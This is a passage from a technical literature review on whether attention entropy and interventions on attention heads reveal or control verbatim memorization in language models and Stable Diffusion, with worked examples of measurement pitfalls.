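A model can memorize a new random string faster after it has memorized others. Speicher and colleagues took a pretrained Pythia model with a billion parameters and trained it on one random string after another. It needed 29 passes to memorize the first string almost perfectly, but only 8 to memorize a new one after 15 others. When they embedded random strings in Wikipedia text, they found the same two phases of learning, although memorization took longer.

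Heads that attend to fixed positions are less likely to appear in ordinarily pretrained models. In both attention studies, every training sequence started at the first position, and the models learned a separate vector for each position. In ordinary pretraining, the same licence or news paragraph can begin anywhere in the context, so a head can't rely on finding a given word of it at a fixed position. Pythia and Llama models also have no separate vector for each position.

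Speicher and colleagues found a corresponding difference in what models use for recall. They kept the last few tokens before a target and replaced everything earlier with random letters from the same alphabet. With a 26-letter alphabet, the pretrained Pythia model could still recall nearly every token when the kept stretch was less than a tenth of the string. The number of random letters before that stretch made little difference, but removing them all sharply reduced accuracy. GPT-2 and OPT, which have position vectors, relied much more on a token's position in the string. Models without pretraining could not recall tokens well from short stretches, which suggests that pretraining teaches models to rely on recent tokens.

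A pretrained model may therefore identify a passage mostly with heads that attend a fixed distance back rather than to a fixed position. The prediction for entropy would be the same for both kinds of head.

Another limitation is that the models in the thesis are small, with 6 and 24 million parameters excluding embeddings, and were trained repeatedly on small datasets. Speicher and colleagues caution that some of their findings might change with real-world data. The most useful next experiment would compare attention entropy on memorized and fresh random sequences, layer by layer, in a model deep enough for its later heads to respond once a sequence has been recognized. Nguyen and colleagues trained 12-layer models that would be suitable, but their published attention maps come from the one-layer model.

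## Experiments that freeze, bypass or remove attention

Sharper attention may be a side effect of processing a memorized passage rather than something that helps the model recite it. Comparing attention weights on recited and other text cannot rule this out, however closely researchers match the texts, so they have to change the attention and check whether the model still recites. Several groups have done this by freezing attention heads during training, bypassing whole layers of attention or removing single heads. Their results show that recitation needs attention, but give little reason to think it needs unusually concentrated attention.

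### The dispute over attention as explanation

The same problem caused a dispute about text classifiers in 2019. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace studied recurrent networks with an attention layer on top. The attention weights correlated only weakly with other measures of which words mattered, such as the change in output when a word was removed. For many inputs, they also found very different attention weights that left the prediction almost unchanged.

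In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights for one input at a time, so there might be no trained model that produces the new weights. They instead trained whole models to make similar predictions with different attention, and the resulting weights were less useful than the original ones when transferred to a simpler classifier. They also fixed the attention to be uniform, which barely reduced accuracy on some tasks. Those tasks therefore could not show whether attention explains a model's predictions.

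Neither side claimed that an attention weight is itself proof that the weight matters. Attention entropy is an even less direct measure of what a head contributes. If two positions hold the same value vector, a head produces the same output whether it puts all its weight on one or splits it equally between them, but its entropy is 0 in the first case and 0.69 nats in the second.

### What memorized tokens depend on

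In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts trained pairs of models that differed almost only in what they had memorized. They continued training two copies of a Pythia checkpoint on the same data, but inserted extra passages at regular intervals for one copy. They took the passages from documents published after the Pile was compiled and checked that the passages had little overlap with it. These pairs come close to the strictest comparison for recitation, in which the text stays the same and the only difference is whether the model has memorized it.

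The researchers then tested which tokens of a recited continuation depended on the prefix. They replaced the vector at one prefix position in one layer with the vector the model had computed there for a random text. If the next token changed, it depended on the original vector. They repeated this across positions and layers for 50 passages in a model with 160 million parameters.

Some memorized tokens did not depend on the prefix in this way, and their share grew later in the continuation. They often depended on recent text, as tokens in any text do. For example, a closing bracket depended on the opening one. In passages without clear structure, tokens depended on more of the prefix, especially its rarer words. This fits the suspicion of Stoehr and colleagues that rare words are important in GPT-Neo. Most dependencies ran through the middle layers, where vectors represent more than the word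 at their own position.

Recitation can survive changes to the text that triggers it. In a test on the opening of the first Harry Potter book, Pythia-6.9B still described the Dursleys as "perfectly normal, thank you very much" after the researchers changed their house number to ten or their street to Oak Street. Changing "Dursley" to "Weasley" stopped the recitation, but another version with "Weasley" and slightly different wording did not, so even a distinctive name was not strictly necessary. A detector that relied on sharp attention to such a name could miss recitation triggered by other cues, as well as the many tokens that the model fills in by ordinary prediction.

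Huang and colleagues also copied internal activity from the model that had memorized the passages into its twin. The twin could then produce the next one or two memorized tokens, but almost never four. To measure how much each layer had changed, they compared copying a layer's output with copying only its input and letting the twin's own weights compute the output. In most attention and feed-forward layers, copying the input alone achieved more than half of the layer's effect on the next token. The twin's attention layers could thus reproduce much of the effect without having trained on the passage. The exceptions, at around 30%, were attention in layers 1 and 4 and the feed-forward networks in layers 1 and 3, counting from zero.

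### Memorizing with frozen heads

If recitation required attention heads to learn a special pattern for each passage, a model with frozen heads should be unable to memorize new text. Huang and colleagues tested this by continuing to train the 160-million-parameter model with only the feed-forward weights, only the attention weights, or all weights trainable.

When a passage appeared once in every 10,000 training examples, the model with frozen heads memorized 40 tokens on average, about 80% as many as the fully trainable model. Neither partly frozen model memorized the passage when it appeared once in every 50,000 examples. Heads trained on general language were evidently good enough to support recitation when the passage appeared often.

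The 40-token figure is a best case, because the researchers prompted the model with stretches of 8 to 64 tokens from throughout each passage and kept the longest exact match. They excluded prompts that already contained the start of the continuation, so the model could not produce a match by copying from the prompt.

The failure at the lower frequency has several possible causes. Trainable heads may help a model learn from rarer examples, or freezing them may hurt because it leaves fewer weights to adjust. The model may also have forgotten more between repetitions. The paper's main experiments compared both frequencies after the same number of repetitions. If this one did too, the model saw each passage equally often but with five times as much other text in between.

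The researchers conclude that feed-forward layers are strictly necessary for verbatim memorization. This is too strong as a general claim, because their experiment had only about half as many trainable attention weights as feed-forward weights, and because Dana and colleagues trained attention-only models that could memorize associations.

Freezing a head fixes its weight matrices, but its attention rows can still change. As the feed-forward layers learn, they change the vectors that later heads receive, so those heads may attend differently. The first layer is an exception because its input comes straight from the token embeddings, which were also frozen. For a given text, its attention rows and their entropy must have been identical before and after the model learned to recite the passage. A sign of recitation could still have appeared in later layers, but Huang and colleagues did not measure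 attention entropy in any of them.

Nguyen and colleagues ran a similar experiment with random bits on one-layer transformers. At regular points in training, they copied the model, froze the copy's attention and trained only its feed-forward network on new sequences. Copies made later in training reached higher accuracy on the new sequences, especially in larger models. Because these models have only one attention layer, training the feed-forward network cannot change any of the model's attention rows for a sequence. Any attention signature would therefore have to be present before the model memorized the sequence.

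Dong and colleagues replaced attention with a fixed random mixture of positions. The resulting model learned 67% of 262,144 random key-value pairs, while an ordinary transformer learned all of them. Freezing only the query and key matrices gave 69%, and freezing the feed-forward layers gave 19%. Because the fixed mixture is the same for every input, no measure of attention could distinguish a memorized pair from a new one. But the fixed-mixture model was much worse than an ordinary transformer at predicting natural language, so this extreme case is weak evidence about how a pretrained model recites a paragraph.

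### Bypassing attention in a layer

In *Analyzing Memorization in Large Language Models through the Lens of Model Attribution*, Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025) made every head in a chosen layer put all its attention weight on the current position, so that the layer no longer moved information between positions. They argue that setting the attention output to zero instead would disturb later layers enough to make the model produce gibberish.

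The experiments covered two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters, and four Pythia models, with 1.4 to 12 billion. The tests used 15,000 sequences per family that its models of every size could mostly recite. The GPT-Neo models received 150 tokens and had to produce the next 50, while the Pythia models received 32 and had to produce the next 32. Five benchmarks, including multiple-choice science questions, common-sense questions and the prediction of Wikipedia text, measured general ability. The paper plots the effects and summarizes them in its text as follows.

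| Attention bypassed | Recitation | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| One early layer | Almost none left | Close to chance on benchmarks |
| One layer in the last quarter | Much lower, but less so in larger models | Little changed |
| All layers in any one quarter | Close to zero exact matches | Least harmed when the last quarter is bypassed |

The first layer was partly an exception, because bypassing it sometimes left benchmark scores high even though the model could no longer write coherent text. Scores fell less on tests of physical common sense and school science than on tests of predicting how a passage continues.

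Bypassing attention in any quarter of the model nearly eliminated recitation, so recitation depended on attention at every depth. Only in the last quarter could attention be bypassed without much loss in benchmark performance. These results support a narrower claim than Menta and colleagues' conclusion that attention in the deeper layers is primarily responsible for memorization.

That contrast is partly due to differences between the tests. As in the pruning experiments, a small loss of accuracy per token could greatly reduce exact recitation, whereas a model can sustain much more damage and still choose correctly between two answers. The share of individual suffix tokens predicted correctly also fell, so the exact-match rule does not explain the whole contrast. But without a matched control, such as new text on a familiar template, the experiment cannot show whether late attention matters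 for recitation in particular or for any long, exact continuation.

The paper's theory does not settle this either. For one layer, it bounds the change in the final token's vector by

(1 + ‖W‖) × M × (1 − α) + an approximation error,

where α is the weight that the position normally gives to itself, M is the largest distance between its vector and any earlier one, and W is a linear stand-in for the feed-forward network. If α is already 1, the bypass changes nothing. A change in an early layer also passes through more of the network, which can amplify it. This helps to explain why early bypasses are so destructive, but an upper bound does not measure the actual damage, and nothing in it distinguishes memorized text from new text.

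The experiment's replacement pattern made attention in the layer as concentrated as possible, with zero entropy in every row, but recitation fell. Concentration by itself does not help a model recite if the head attends to the wrong tokens.

The bypass can also activate heads that were idle. Suppose a head puts 0.9 of its weight on a sink with a value vector near zero. Normally, only the remaining 0.1 contributes to the output, but after the bypass the head passes on the current token's value vector at full strength. This added signal, rather than the missing information, could cause some of the loss in recitation.

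### Raising attention entropy

The opposite intervention also impairs recall. In *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning*, Zare Zade, Zhou and colleagues (2026) divided every attention score by a constant τ greater than 1 before the softmax, which flattens the attention rows. With τ = 2, for example, the row (0.85, 0.05, 0.05, 0.05) becomes about (0.58, 0.14, 0.14, 0.14), and its entropy rises from 0.59 to 1.14 nats.

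The researchers tested this on a model trained to answer questions about 200 invented authors. As τ increased, the model's prediction loss rose much more on words that carried facts than on grammatical words such as "is" and "the". The researchers infer that recalling facts depends more on precise attention than producing grammatical text does.

Of the experiments described here, this one manipulates entropy most directly, but it does not isolate recall. Factual words are harder to guess from grammar, so many kinds of damage would probably affect them more than other words. Smoothing also weakens sinks. In a row of 32 positions with 0.90 on a sink and the rest spread evenly, τ = 2 reduces the sink's weight to 0.35, so a nearly idle head mixes in a large amount of irrelevant information. A useful control would put facts about a new author in the prompt and apply the same smoothing. If answers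 based on the prompt got worse by the same amount, sharp attention would be a general requirement for finding specific information rather than a feature of memory. The experiment also tested answers to questions, not recited passages.

### Removing a single head

*Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* reports a more selective intervention. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues measured which parts of Pythia's training pushed the model towards reproducing memorized sequences. Early in training, recited sequences with many copies tended to push the attention heads in the lower layers in a shared direction. The researchers therefore set the weights of each head to zero, one head at a time, in the three attention layers where this effect was strongest.

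Most heads had little effect on recitation when removed, but removing head 0 in layer 0, the first layer, left only 5 extractable sequences among those with more than five copies in the training data and 1 among the rarer ones. According to the appendix, these counts come from 64 sequences, and its list of data has 32 of each kind. A few may not have been extractable to begin with, because the researchers could not reproduce 10% to 20% of the published list on their own hardware.

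The paper does not name the model behind these two counts, but its default is the one-billion-parameter Pythia. It reports that removing a single head could suppress recitation in models up to that size. The researchers found no such head in models with 1.4 billion parameters or more. In those models, the function may be spread over several heads or located in layers they did not search.

Removing the head reduced general ability but did not destroy it. Average loss on non-memorized control text rose by about 0.25, a 28% increase in perplexity, which is large for a single head. The researchers also zeroed scattered weights chosen for their influence on memorized text. Zeroing about one in 50,000 of the eligible weights could stop recitation entirely, with smaller increases in control loss. The head therefore probably helps the model process all text as well as contributing to recitation.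 A good comparison would be another head whose removal raises loss on ordinary text by the same amount.

Both this study and the one by Menta and colleagues tested each sequence with only one prefix, so they may have blocked recitation from that prefix but not from other prompts. Huang and colleagues demonstrated this risk in GPT-Neo 125M after training it to forget certain passages. They tried about 1,000 variants of each prompt, moving the point where it ended or replacing words with similar ones. For two of the three forgetting methods, the share of passages from which they could extract all 50 tokens rose from 22% to 56%.

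### Early and late layers

The early-layer and late-layer findings can be partly reconciled if recitation is a chain of steps, because removing any step could then stop it. Early heads may combine neighbouring words into a description of the context, which later layers use to retrieve the continuation and the last layers turn into a choice of token. This is only a sketch, but it fits the finding that bypassing any quarter of the layers nearly ends recitation.

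The studies also intervene in different ways. Bypassing an early layer disables all its heads and destroys the model's general ability, whereas removing one head leaves the others intact. A late layer can be bypassed whole because the model has already done most of the computation that other tasks need. A head in the first layer and a layer in the last quarter can therefore both matter to the same recitation.

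*Guess or Recall?* instead links the disagreement to the kind of memorized text. Lower layers are more informative for guessed text, and upper layers for recalled text. This may partly explain the disagreement, but it does not account for the head in Pythia's first layer, because Eichin and colleagues had removed code and sequences with repeated phrases from their sample, so guessed text should have been uncommon in it.

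### Necessary heads and informative heads

Removing a head tests whether recitation depends on it, not whether its attention entropy reveals recitation. For example, recitation largely stops without head 0 in Pythia's first layer, but this head, like the heads of a one-layer model, computes its scores before the model has retrieved anything. Training may have strengthened its score for a pair of words that occurs in a memorized passage, but the same pair would get the same score in a new text. The head's entropy can therefore reflect the wording of the prompt but not whether the model has retrieved the passage.

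A head's attention can also indicate recitation even when the head isn't needed for it. Suppose a late head puts more weight on its sink whenever the feed-forward layers have already supplied the next token of a memorized passage. The resulting drop in entropy could be a reliable sign of recitation, but if the sink's value vector is close to zero, removing the head would barely affect the output.

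Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro used pruning to suppress recitation. Pruning has the same limitation, because it removes a head's entire output along with any effect of its concentration. To test the role of concentration, an experiment must change the head's attention rows and leave the rest of the head in place.

The paired models built by Huang and colleagues could be used to test whether recitation needs a special attention pattern. Researchers could give both models the same passage, record the attention rows of the model that was not trained on it, and substitute them into the model that had memorized it. If that model still recited the passage, recitation would not need a special pattern. If it failed, researchers could substitute the rows one head at a time to find which heads mattered, then check whether those heads had lower attention entropy in the model that had memorized the passage.

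## How the signals vary across heads, layers, prompt lengths and architectures

Researchers have measured attention on memorized text in only a few models, and almost no two studies used the same measure on the same kind of text.

| Study | Model | Texts compared | Measure | Direction of effect | Layers | Controls for sinks / predictability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro | Pythia-2.8B, GPT-2-XL | Recitable and other training text | Mean entropy, saturated rows | Slightly sharper on recitable text; entropy gap reversed in GPT-2-XL after pruning | All, averaged | No / no |
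| Zaree and colleagues | OPT-6.7B | Members and non-members | Divergence from uniform attention | Sharper on members | All, clearest in deeper layers | No / no |
| Stoehr and colleagues | GPT-Neo 125M | All paragraphs pooled | Attention by token frequency | One head favours rare tokens; no separate result for recited text | Second of 12 | Sink an unlikely cause / no |
| *Guess or Recall?* | Pythia, 2.8B to 12B | Guessed, recalled and non-memorized text | Shape of attention maps | Different patterns; no result for entropy | Lower for guessed, upper for recalled | No / no |
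| Álvarez Lucendo | One-layer transformer | Memorized sequences with one, two or three deciding tokens | Peak weight | Flatter with more deciding tokens | The only layer | No / no unmemorized text |
| Nguyen and colleagues | One-layer transformer | Memorized random bits | Attention maps | Heads read fixed positions | The only layer | No / random text, but no unmemorized strings |

Only two studies (Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro; Zaree and colleagues) measured attention concentration on two groups of natural text. Both found more concentrated attention on the group where they expected it, but one study tested recitation and the other tested membership in the training data, so neither result replicates the other.

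### Differences between layers

Studies disagree about which layers matter, and interventions have not settled the question. Eichin and colleagues found a crucial attention head in Pythia's first layer, while Menta and colleagues found that bypassing the last quarter of the layers suppressed recitation with the least damage to the model's general abilities.

Attention entropy also varies with depth on text unrelated to recitation. *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) plots entropy by layer for models trained on grid puzzles. In the selected cases with ordinary self-attention, entropy fell with depth. The paper describes these cases as exploratory and cautions against generalizing from them about architecture. OPT-6.7B showed a similar trend on both members and non-members. Sharp attention in a deep layer is therefore weak evidence of memorization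 unless attention in the same layer is less sharp on comparable text.

Zaree and colleagues also tested how much each layer of Pythia-1.4B reveals about whether a text was in the training data. They used biomedical papers from PubMed Central and trained classifiers on perturbation features from single layers, from the lower, middle and upper layers, and from all 24. Every layer carried some information, and classifiers did better with groups of layers and best with the full set. The researchers conclude that memorization is spread across the model. But a classifier with more features can also pick up more of any other difference between papers in the training data and papers outside it, so the improvement does not show that each layer holds part of the memory.

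Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro reach a similar conclusion from pruning. They removed different heads depending on whether they used the Wikipedia or LAMBADA benchmark to choose them, and recitation fell sharply in both cases. They infer that memorization does not depend on one small group of heads.

### What averaging over heads hides

Averaging over a layer can hide the behavior of the relevant head. In one example from Stoehr and colleagues, the gradients of GPT-Neo's rare-token head were somewhat opposite to those of the other heads in its layer, so an average over all 12 heads would mainly reflect the other 11.

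The measured entropy also depends on the order of averaging. Researchers can compute the entropy of each head's row and then average the results, or average the rows and then compute the entropy of the combined row. Suppose 16 heads each put all their weight on a different position. Each row has zero entropy, so the average is zero. The combined row is uniform over 16 positions, so its entropy is ln 16, or 2.77 nats. The heads in the one-layer model of Nguyen and colleagues specialize in particular positions, so the two methods could give very different results there.

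When attention rows from several heads are combined, the entropy of the combined row is never lower than the heads' average entropy, and the difference grows as the heads disagree more. If recitation made the heads attend to the same token, the combined row's entropy would fall even if no head's attention became more concentrated. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro avoid this problem by computing entropy for each head separately.

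Their printed formula also sums only over earlier positions, leaving out the weight a position gives to itself. If their code follows the formula, a head that splits its weight equally between the current token and the one before it scores 0.35 nats instead of 0.69. Two studies that both report "mean attention entropy" may therefore be reporting different quantities.

### Choosing the best of a thousand heads

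Looking at heads one by one avoids the averaging problem but creates a statistical one. Pythia-2.8B has 1,024 heads. Suppose that none of them responds to recitation, and that a researcher tests each for a difference between two sets of texts, using a threshold that an unresponsive head passes by chance 1% of the time. The expected number of false positives is

1,024 × 0.01 ≈ 10.

If no head carried a real signal, testing all 1,200 heads in GPT-2-XL at the 1% significance level would produce an average of 12 false positives. For Pythia's 1,024 heads, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰²⁴, or more than 99.99%, if the heads were independent. Testing three measures at three prompt lengths in Pythia would mean 9,216 tests and about 92 false positives.

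The heads' results are not independent, because all heads process the same texts. This doesn't change the number of heads expected to pass the threshold by chance, but it makes the actual number much more variable. For example, if one set happened to contain more texts that open with a line break, hundreds of heads with sinks could pass together. A large number of significant heads is therefore not much stronger evidence than a small number.

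One way to correct for testing many heads is to divide the significance threshold by the number of tests, but the resulting threshold of about 0.00001 per head makes small effects hard to detect. Another is to choose the best head on half the texts and test only that head on the other half, which returns the chance of a false positive to 1%. Variants of the same passage must stay in the same half. Otherwise, a licence with copies in both halves would be used both to choose the head and to test it.

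Zaree and colleagues test their classifier on held-out texts, but they don't do this for the separation they report for their best single heads. Stoehr and colleagues have a partial safeguard. They chose their head by its gradients and then found that, of all 144 heads, it had the strongest preference for rare tokens. The chance of this would be 1 in 144 if the two properties were unrelated, but they are partly related because the gradient of a head's value matrix depends on where the head attends.

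Held-out data protects only against chance findings. An effect of predictability would also appear in new texts from the same two groups, so researchers would still need a control matched for predictability.

### Row length and the entropy ceiling

The entropy ceiling, ln n, rises by 0.69 nats each time the length of a row doubles. Dividing by the ceiling gives a normalized entropy,

H_norm = H ÷ ln n,

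which runs from 0 to 1 for any row with more than one position. This seems to solve the length problem, but it does so only for some heads. The table shows three heads that behave in the same way at every length. Each cell gives raw entropy in nats, then normalized entropy.

| Head | n = 32 | n = 128 | n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attends equally to all positions | 3.47 / 1.00 | 4.85 / 1.00 | 6.24 / 1.00 |
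| Attends equally to the last four positions | 1.39 / 0.40 | 1.39 / 0.29 | 1.39 / 0.22 |
| Puts 0.90 on a sink and spreads the rest equally | 0.67 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.15 |

Normalizing entropy removes the effect of length for the uniform head, but it makes the head with a fixed span of four look more concentrated as the text grows. For the head with a sink, raw entropy rises with length while normalized entropy falls. If the memorized texts were longer than the others, raw entropy could therefore be higher on them and normalized entropy lower, even if the head behaved the same way on both. Reporting both measures is useful, but comparing texts of equal length is safer than relying on either measure.

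Length also complicates comparisons between extraction tests. If the measurements cover both prefix and suffix, the maximum possible entropy, averaged over all rows, is 2.55 nats at k = 16, 3.21 at k = 32 and 3.64 at k = 50. This rise of 1.09 nats is at least eight times the entropy gap in Pythia-2.8B. Groups of equal length can still be compared, but a mean measured at one value of k cannot serve as the baseline for another.

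The same problem arises within a single text, because each new token lengthens the attention row. The raw entropy of a diffuse head would drift upwards during generation even if the model recited throughout. A detector would need to compare each row with ordinary rows from the same head at the same position.

### Prompt length and the start of the context

Earlier research suggested that longer prompts bring out more memorized text. Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, found that this depends on where the prompt begins. They trained Llama-style models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, about 2% of them from Project Gutenberg books. Some of the book extracts were in groups of 500, and each group appeared in the training data a set number of times, from 1 to 128. Every extract began with a start-of-document marker and was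 8,192 tokens long, exactly filling the context window.

Short prompts worked best when they started with the extract's opening words. From the first 50 tokens, the largest model reproduced 8,000 tokens without a mistake for 248 of the 500 extracts it had seen 128 times. Over one such recitation, the maximum possible attention entropy rises from 3.9 to 9.0 nats as the context grows. Longer prompts from the same starting point reduced recall in the smaller models, but the largest model's recall stayed high.

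The researchers also began prompts further into an extract, skipping its opening tokens, and recall fell sharply. Longer prompts helped in this case, as the earlier research would predict, but never brought recall back to the level of a prompt from the start of the extract. The 8-billion-parameter model was no better than the 3-billion one at overcoming the shift.

Xu and colleagues conclude that models use the earliest tokens in the context as anchors for retrieval. Their design leaves some doubt about the effect of prompt length, because the text to be recited changes with it. Each prompt starts at the beginning of an extract, so after a 5,000-token prompt the model must recite a suffix that begins 5,000 tokens into the extract. Keeping the same suffix and extending the prompt backwards would separate the effect of prompt length from that of the recited text.

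The k-extractability test has a related weakness. Increasing k lengthens both the prompt and the suffix, which can make results misleading. In five of Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro's six combinations of model and benchmark, more sequences were still extractable after learned pruning at k = 50 than at k = 16 or 32, even though the model had to reproduce 50 tokens correctly. The longer prompts may have helped the pruned models. But sequences that qualify at k = 50 have already passed a harder test, so the models may have memorized them better.

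Xu and colleagues link their finding to attention sinks, since both involve the first tokens of the context. However, they measured recall, not attention weights, and one of their experiments is evidence against a special role for the document marker. When they retrained the smallest model so that no token could attend to the marker, recall from the start of an extract barely changed, so the opening words were evidently enough of a cue. When the prompt began 50 tokens into the extract, the retrained model did slightly better in some cases, by up to about 40 tokens in a suffix of 500. Another token may have become the sink, in which case attention entropy could have changed considerably even though recall from the start did not.

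Position in the training window is therefore another property to match. The public list of memorized Pythia sequences comes from the start of each window, so comparison texts from later positions would differ in how the model saw them during training as well as in whether it could recite them.

Failed recitation could also produce sharp attention. When the models trained on mixed data could not retrieve an extract, they often drifted into repetitive text. Heads that copy from earlier in the context would then have many matches and might attend to them sharply. A detector based on low entropy could wrongly flag these loops as recitation.

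### Baseline entropy in four small models

Attention entropy differs between models even when they answer the same questions. In *Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models*, Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues (2026) recorded it in four models as they answered 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions. The questions did not test recitation. The average ceiling in the table is the mean of ln n over the generated positions, calculated from the average lengths in the paper.

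| Model | Prompt / generated tokens | Output entropy | Attention entropy | Average ceiling | Attention entropy ÷ ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 46 / 360 | 0.57 | 1.81 | 5.29 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 19 / 133 | 0.68 | 2.40 | 4.33 | 0.55 |
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 16 / 26 | 0.12 | 1.90 | 3.35 | 0.57 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 23 / 431 | 0.37 | 1.97 | 5.28 | 0.37 |

The highest and lowest means differ by 0.59, more than four times the gap between memorized and other text in Pythia-2.8B. A threshold tuned on one model could therefore classify nearly all or none of another model's text as recitation.

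Length accounts for some of the differences. The DeepSeek model's raw entropy is well below Gemma's, but its answers averaged only 26 tokens, and relative to the ceiling its attention is slightly more diffuse than Gemma's. (Adeseye and colleagues describe DeepSeek's attention entropy as the lowest, but their table gives a lower value for Llama.) The ratios are rough because they use average lengths and assume that the entropies are in nats. They also do not isolate the effect of architecture, because normalization has the faults described above and the models differ in training data and in the answers they gave.

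Confidence does not explain how these models rank by attention entropy either. DeepSeek had by far the most confident output, as measured by output entropy, but Llama had the lowest attention entropy, even though its output entropy was more than four times as high as DeepSeek's. Within a single model, more confident output may still go with sharper attention from text to text.

### Attention designs that change the measure

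Some architectures change what the entropy of an attention row means. We can work out these changes from the architecture, without knowing how the model behaves during recitation.

In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values but keep their own queries. Each head still has its own attention row, so entropy is defined the same way. But because heads in a group compare their queries with identical keys, including the key of any sink, their rows may be more alike than those of fully separate heads. If 32 heads share 8 sets of keys, they may therefore provide much less independent evidence than 32 separate heads would.

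With sliding-window attention, a head can attend only to the latest w positions, so its maximum entropy stops rising at ln w. Once the text is longer than the window, the first token can no longer act as a sink, and the head's entropy could change abruptly for reasons unrelated to the text. Many models combine windowed and full layers. With a window of 128 tokens and a text of 4,096, the maximum entropy is 4.85 nats in the windowed layers and 8.32 in the full ones, so an average over the whole model mixes two scales. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro say their findings might not apply to GPT-Neo, which alternates local and global attention.

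Gated attention multiplies a head's output by a value that depends on the current token. Because the gate can suppress the output of an idle head, the head relies less on an attention sink. An idle head in an ordinary transformer usually has low entropy, but an idle gated head can have any entropy because the gate discards its output. Researchers would need to record the gate values along with the attention rows and give less weight to rows whose output the gate suppresses.

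A learned sink adds an extra score to the softmax denominator without adding a token or a value vector. If it takes a share s, the weights on real tokens sum to 1 − s. Putting these weights into the entropy formula without rescaling gives

−(1 − s) ln(1 − s) + (1 − s)H_r,

where H_r is again the sink-removed entropy. With 31 other positions weighted equally, the result is 0.57 nats when s is 0.90 and 0.32 when s is 0.95, although H_r is 3.43 in both cases. The sink still distorts the measurement, even though it no longer appears in the attention row. The advantage of this design is that researchers know exactly where the sink is, and can report s and H_r separately without searching for it.

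Some designs without softmax remove the constraint that attention weights sum to 1, as in the small models that Gu and colleagues trained with independent scores for each position. Researchers can rescale positive weights to sum to 1, but this discards the original total, which shows how active the head is. Linear attention compresses the earlier tokens into a running summary of fixed size, so the model never computes a row of weights over positions. Researchers can sometimes reconstruct equivalent weights from the queries and keys, but some versions allow negative weights, for which entropy has no meaning. In a model that mixes linear and softmax layers, attention entropy describes only the softmax layers.

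The language-model measurements in the opening table all come from base models or small experimental transformers. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro say it is unclear whether their results extend to larger or instruction-tuned models. Adeseye and colleagues studied instruction-tuned models, but not memorized passages. Chat formats could themselves affect the signals, because they usually place their own tokens before the user's text, so a passage no longer comes first in the context. Tests on closed commercial models would need the developer's cooperation, since outsiders generally cannot read the attention weights.

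### Text-to-image models

In image generators, memorization can coincide with higher attention entropy. *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention* (Ren, Li and colleagues, 2024) studies Stable Diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image appears. At each step, cross-attention determines how much each part of the developing image draws on each token of the prompt. Every prompt starts with a beginning token. Much like a sink in a language model, this token contains no information about the words that follow, because the text encoder reads from left to right.

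For ordinary prompts, the beginning token received more than 80% of the attention on average at every step, and its share grew as the image took shape, so attention entropy fell quickly. For prompts that made the model reproduce a training image, much more of the attention stayed on a few other tokens. Entropy fell less for these memorized prompts and was higher than for ordinary prompts in the late steps, although it was lower at the first step. Ren and colleagues suggest that the model initially draws meaning from many words of an ordinary prompt but needs only a few tokens of a memorized one.

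Entropy can rise when attention weight moves from a dominant but uninformative token to a cue, as it can with sinks in language models. The higher entropy in the late steps therefore does not mean that the model was drawing on more of the prompt.

The difference may come partly from how Ren and colleagues compute entropy. They average attention over heads, layers and image features, then take the entropy of the combined row. If different heads attended sharply to different tokens of a memorized prompt, averaging would raise the entropy even though each head's attention was concentrated. Their finding therefore does not directly contradict a lower mean entropy per head.

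Two interventions by Ren and colleagues support the importance of the attended tokens. In the first, they removed tokens from the attention calculation, starting with those that received the least weight. Images from memorized prompts barely changed even after they removed 60% of the tokens, while images from ordinary prompts changed much sooner. In the second, they pushed attention back onto the sink-like beginning token by strengthening attention to it and blocking the end marker and padding, which carry a summary of the whole prompt. This helped prevent memorized output, as average similarity to the training images fell from 0.7 to between 0.25 and 0.3.

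Entropy in a single layer at the first step detected memorized prompts with an AUC of 0.993 in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 0.997 in Stable Diffusion 2.0. But the memorized prompts came from a published list of training captions, while ChatGPT wrote the ordinary ones. The two sets may differ in style and length, so part of the accuracy could come from the wording, as in the language-model comparisons. New captions in the style of the memorized ones would be a better control.

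Ren and colleagues found the clearest separation in the fourth and fifteenth of 16 cross-attention layers, at the first step. Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, place the main cause in the first four layers. They scored each head by how much its attention map for the prompt differed from its map for the model's parallel prediction without a prompt. For memorized images, a few heads in the early layers had unusually high scores.

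The criterion for an unusual head is lenient. It requires a score only 0.15 interquartile ranges above the upper quartile, which about 19% of heads would meet if scores were normally distributed. Switching heads off provides stronger evidence. Suppressing the three highest-scoring heads in an early layer greatly reduced similarity to the training images. Suppressing three random heads had a moderate effect, and suppressing the three lowest-scoring heads had almost none.

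The researchers then used a milder method, which removes only the part of a head's output that the prompt adds. The table shows how applying it to different layers, numbered from zero, affected similarity to the training image.

| Layers suppressed | Similarity, version 1.4 | Similarity, version 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.63 |
| 0–3 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| 4–7 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 8–11 | 0.44 | 0.62 |
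| 12–15 | 0.40 | 0.63 |

Suppressing the first four layers had by far the largest effect in both versions, but it made the images match their prompts slightly less well. In version 2.0, suppressing the last four layers had almost no effect. The layer that best reveals memorization may therefore differ from the layers that produce it, although the two studies used different scores. Lian and colleagues did not base their score on entropy, and a head's attention map can change a lot in response to a prompt without becoming more concentrated.
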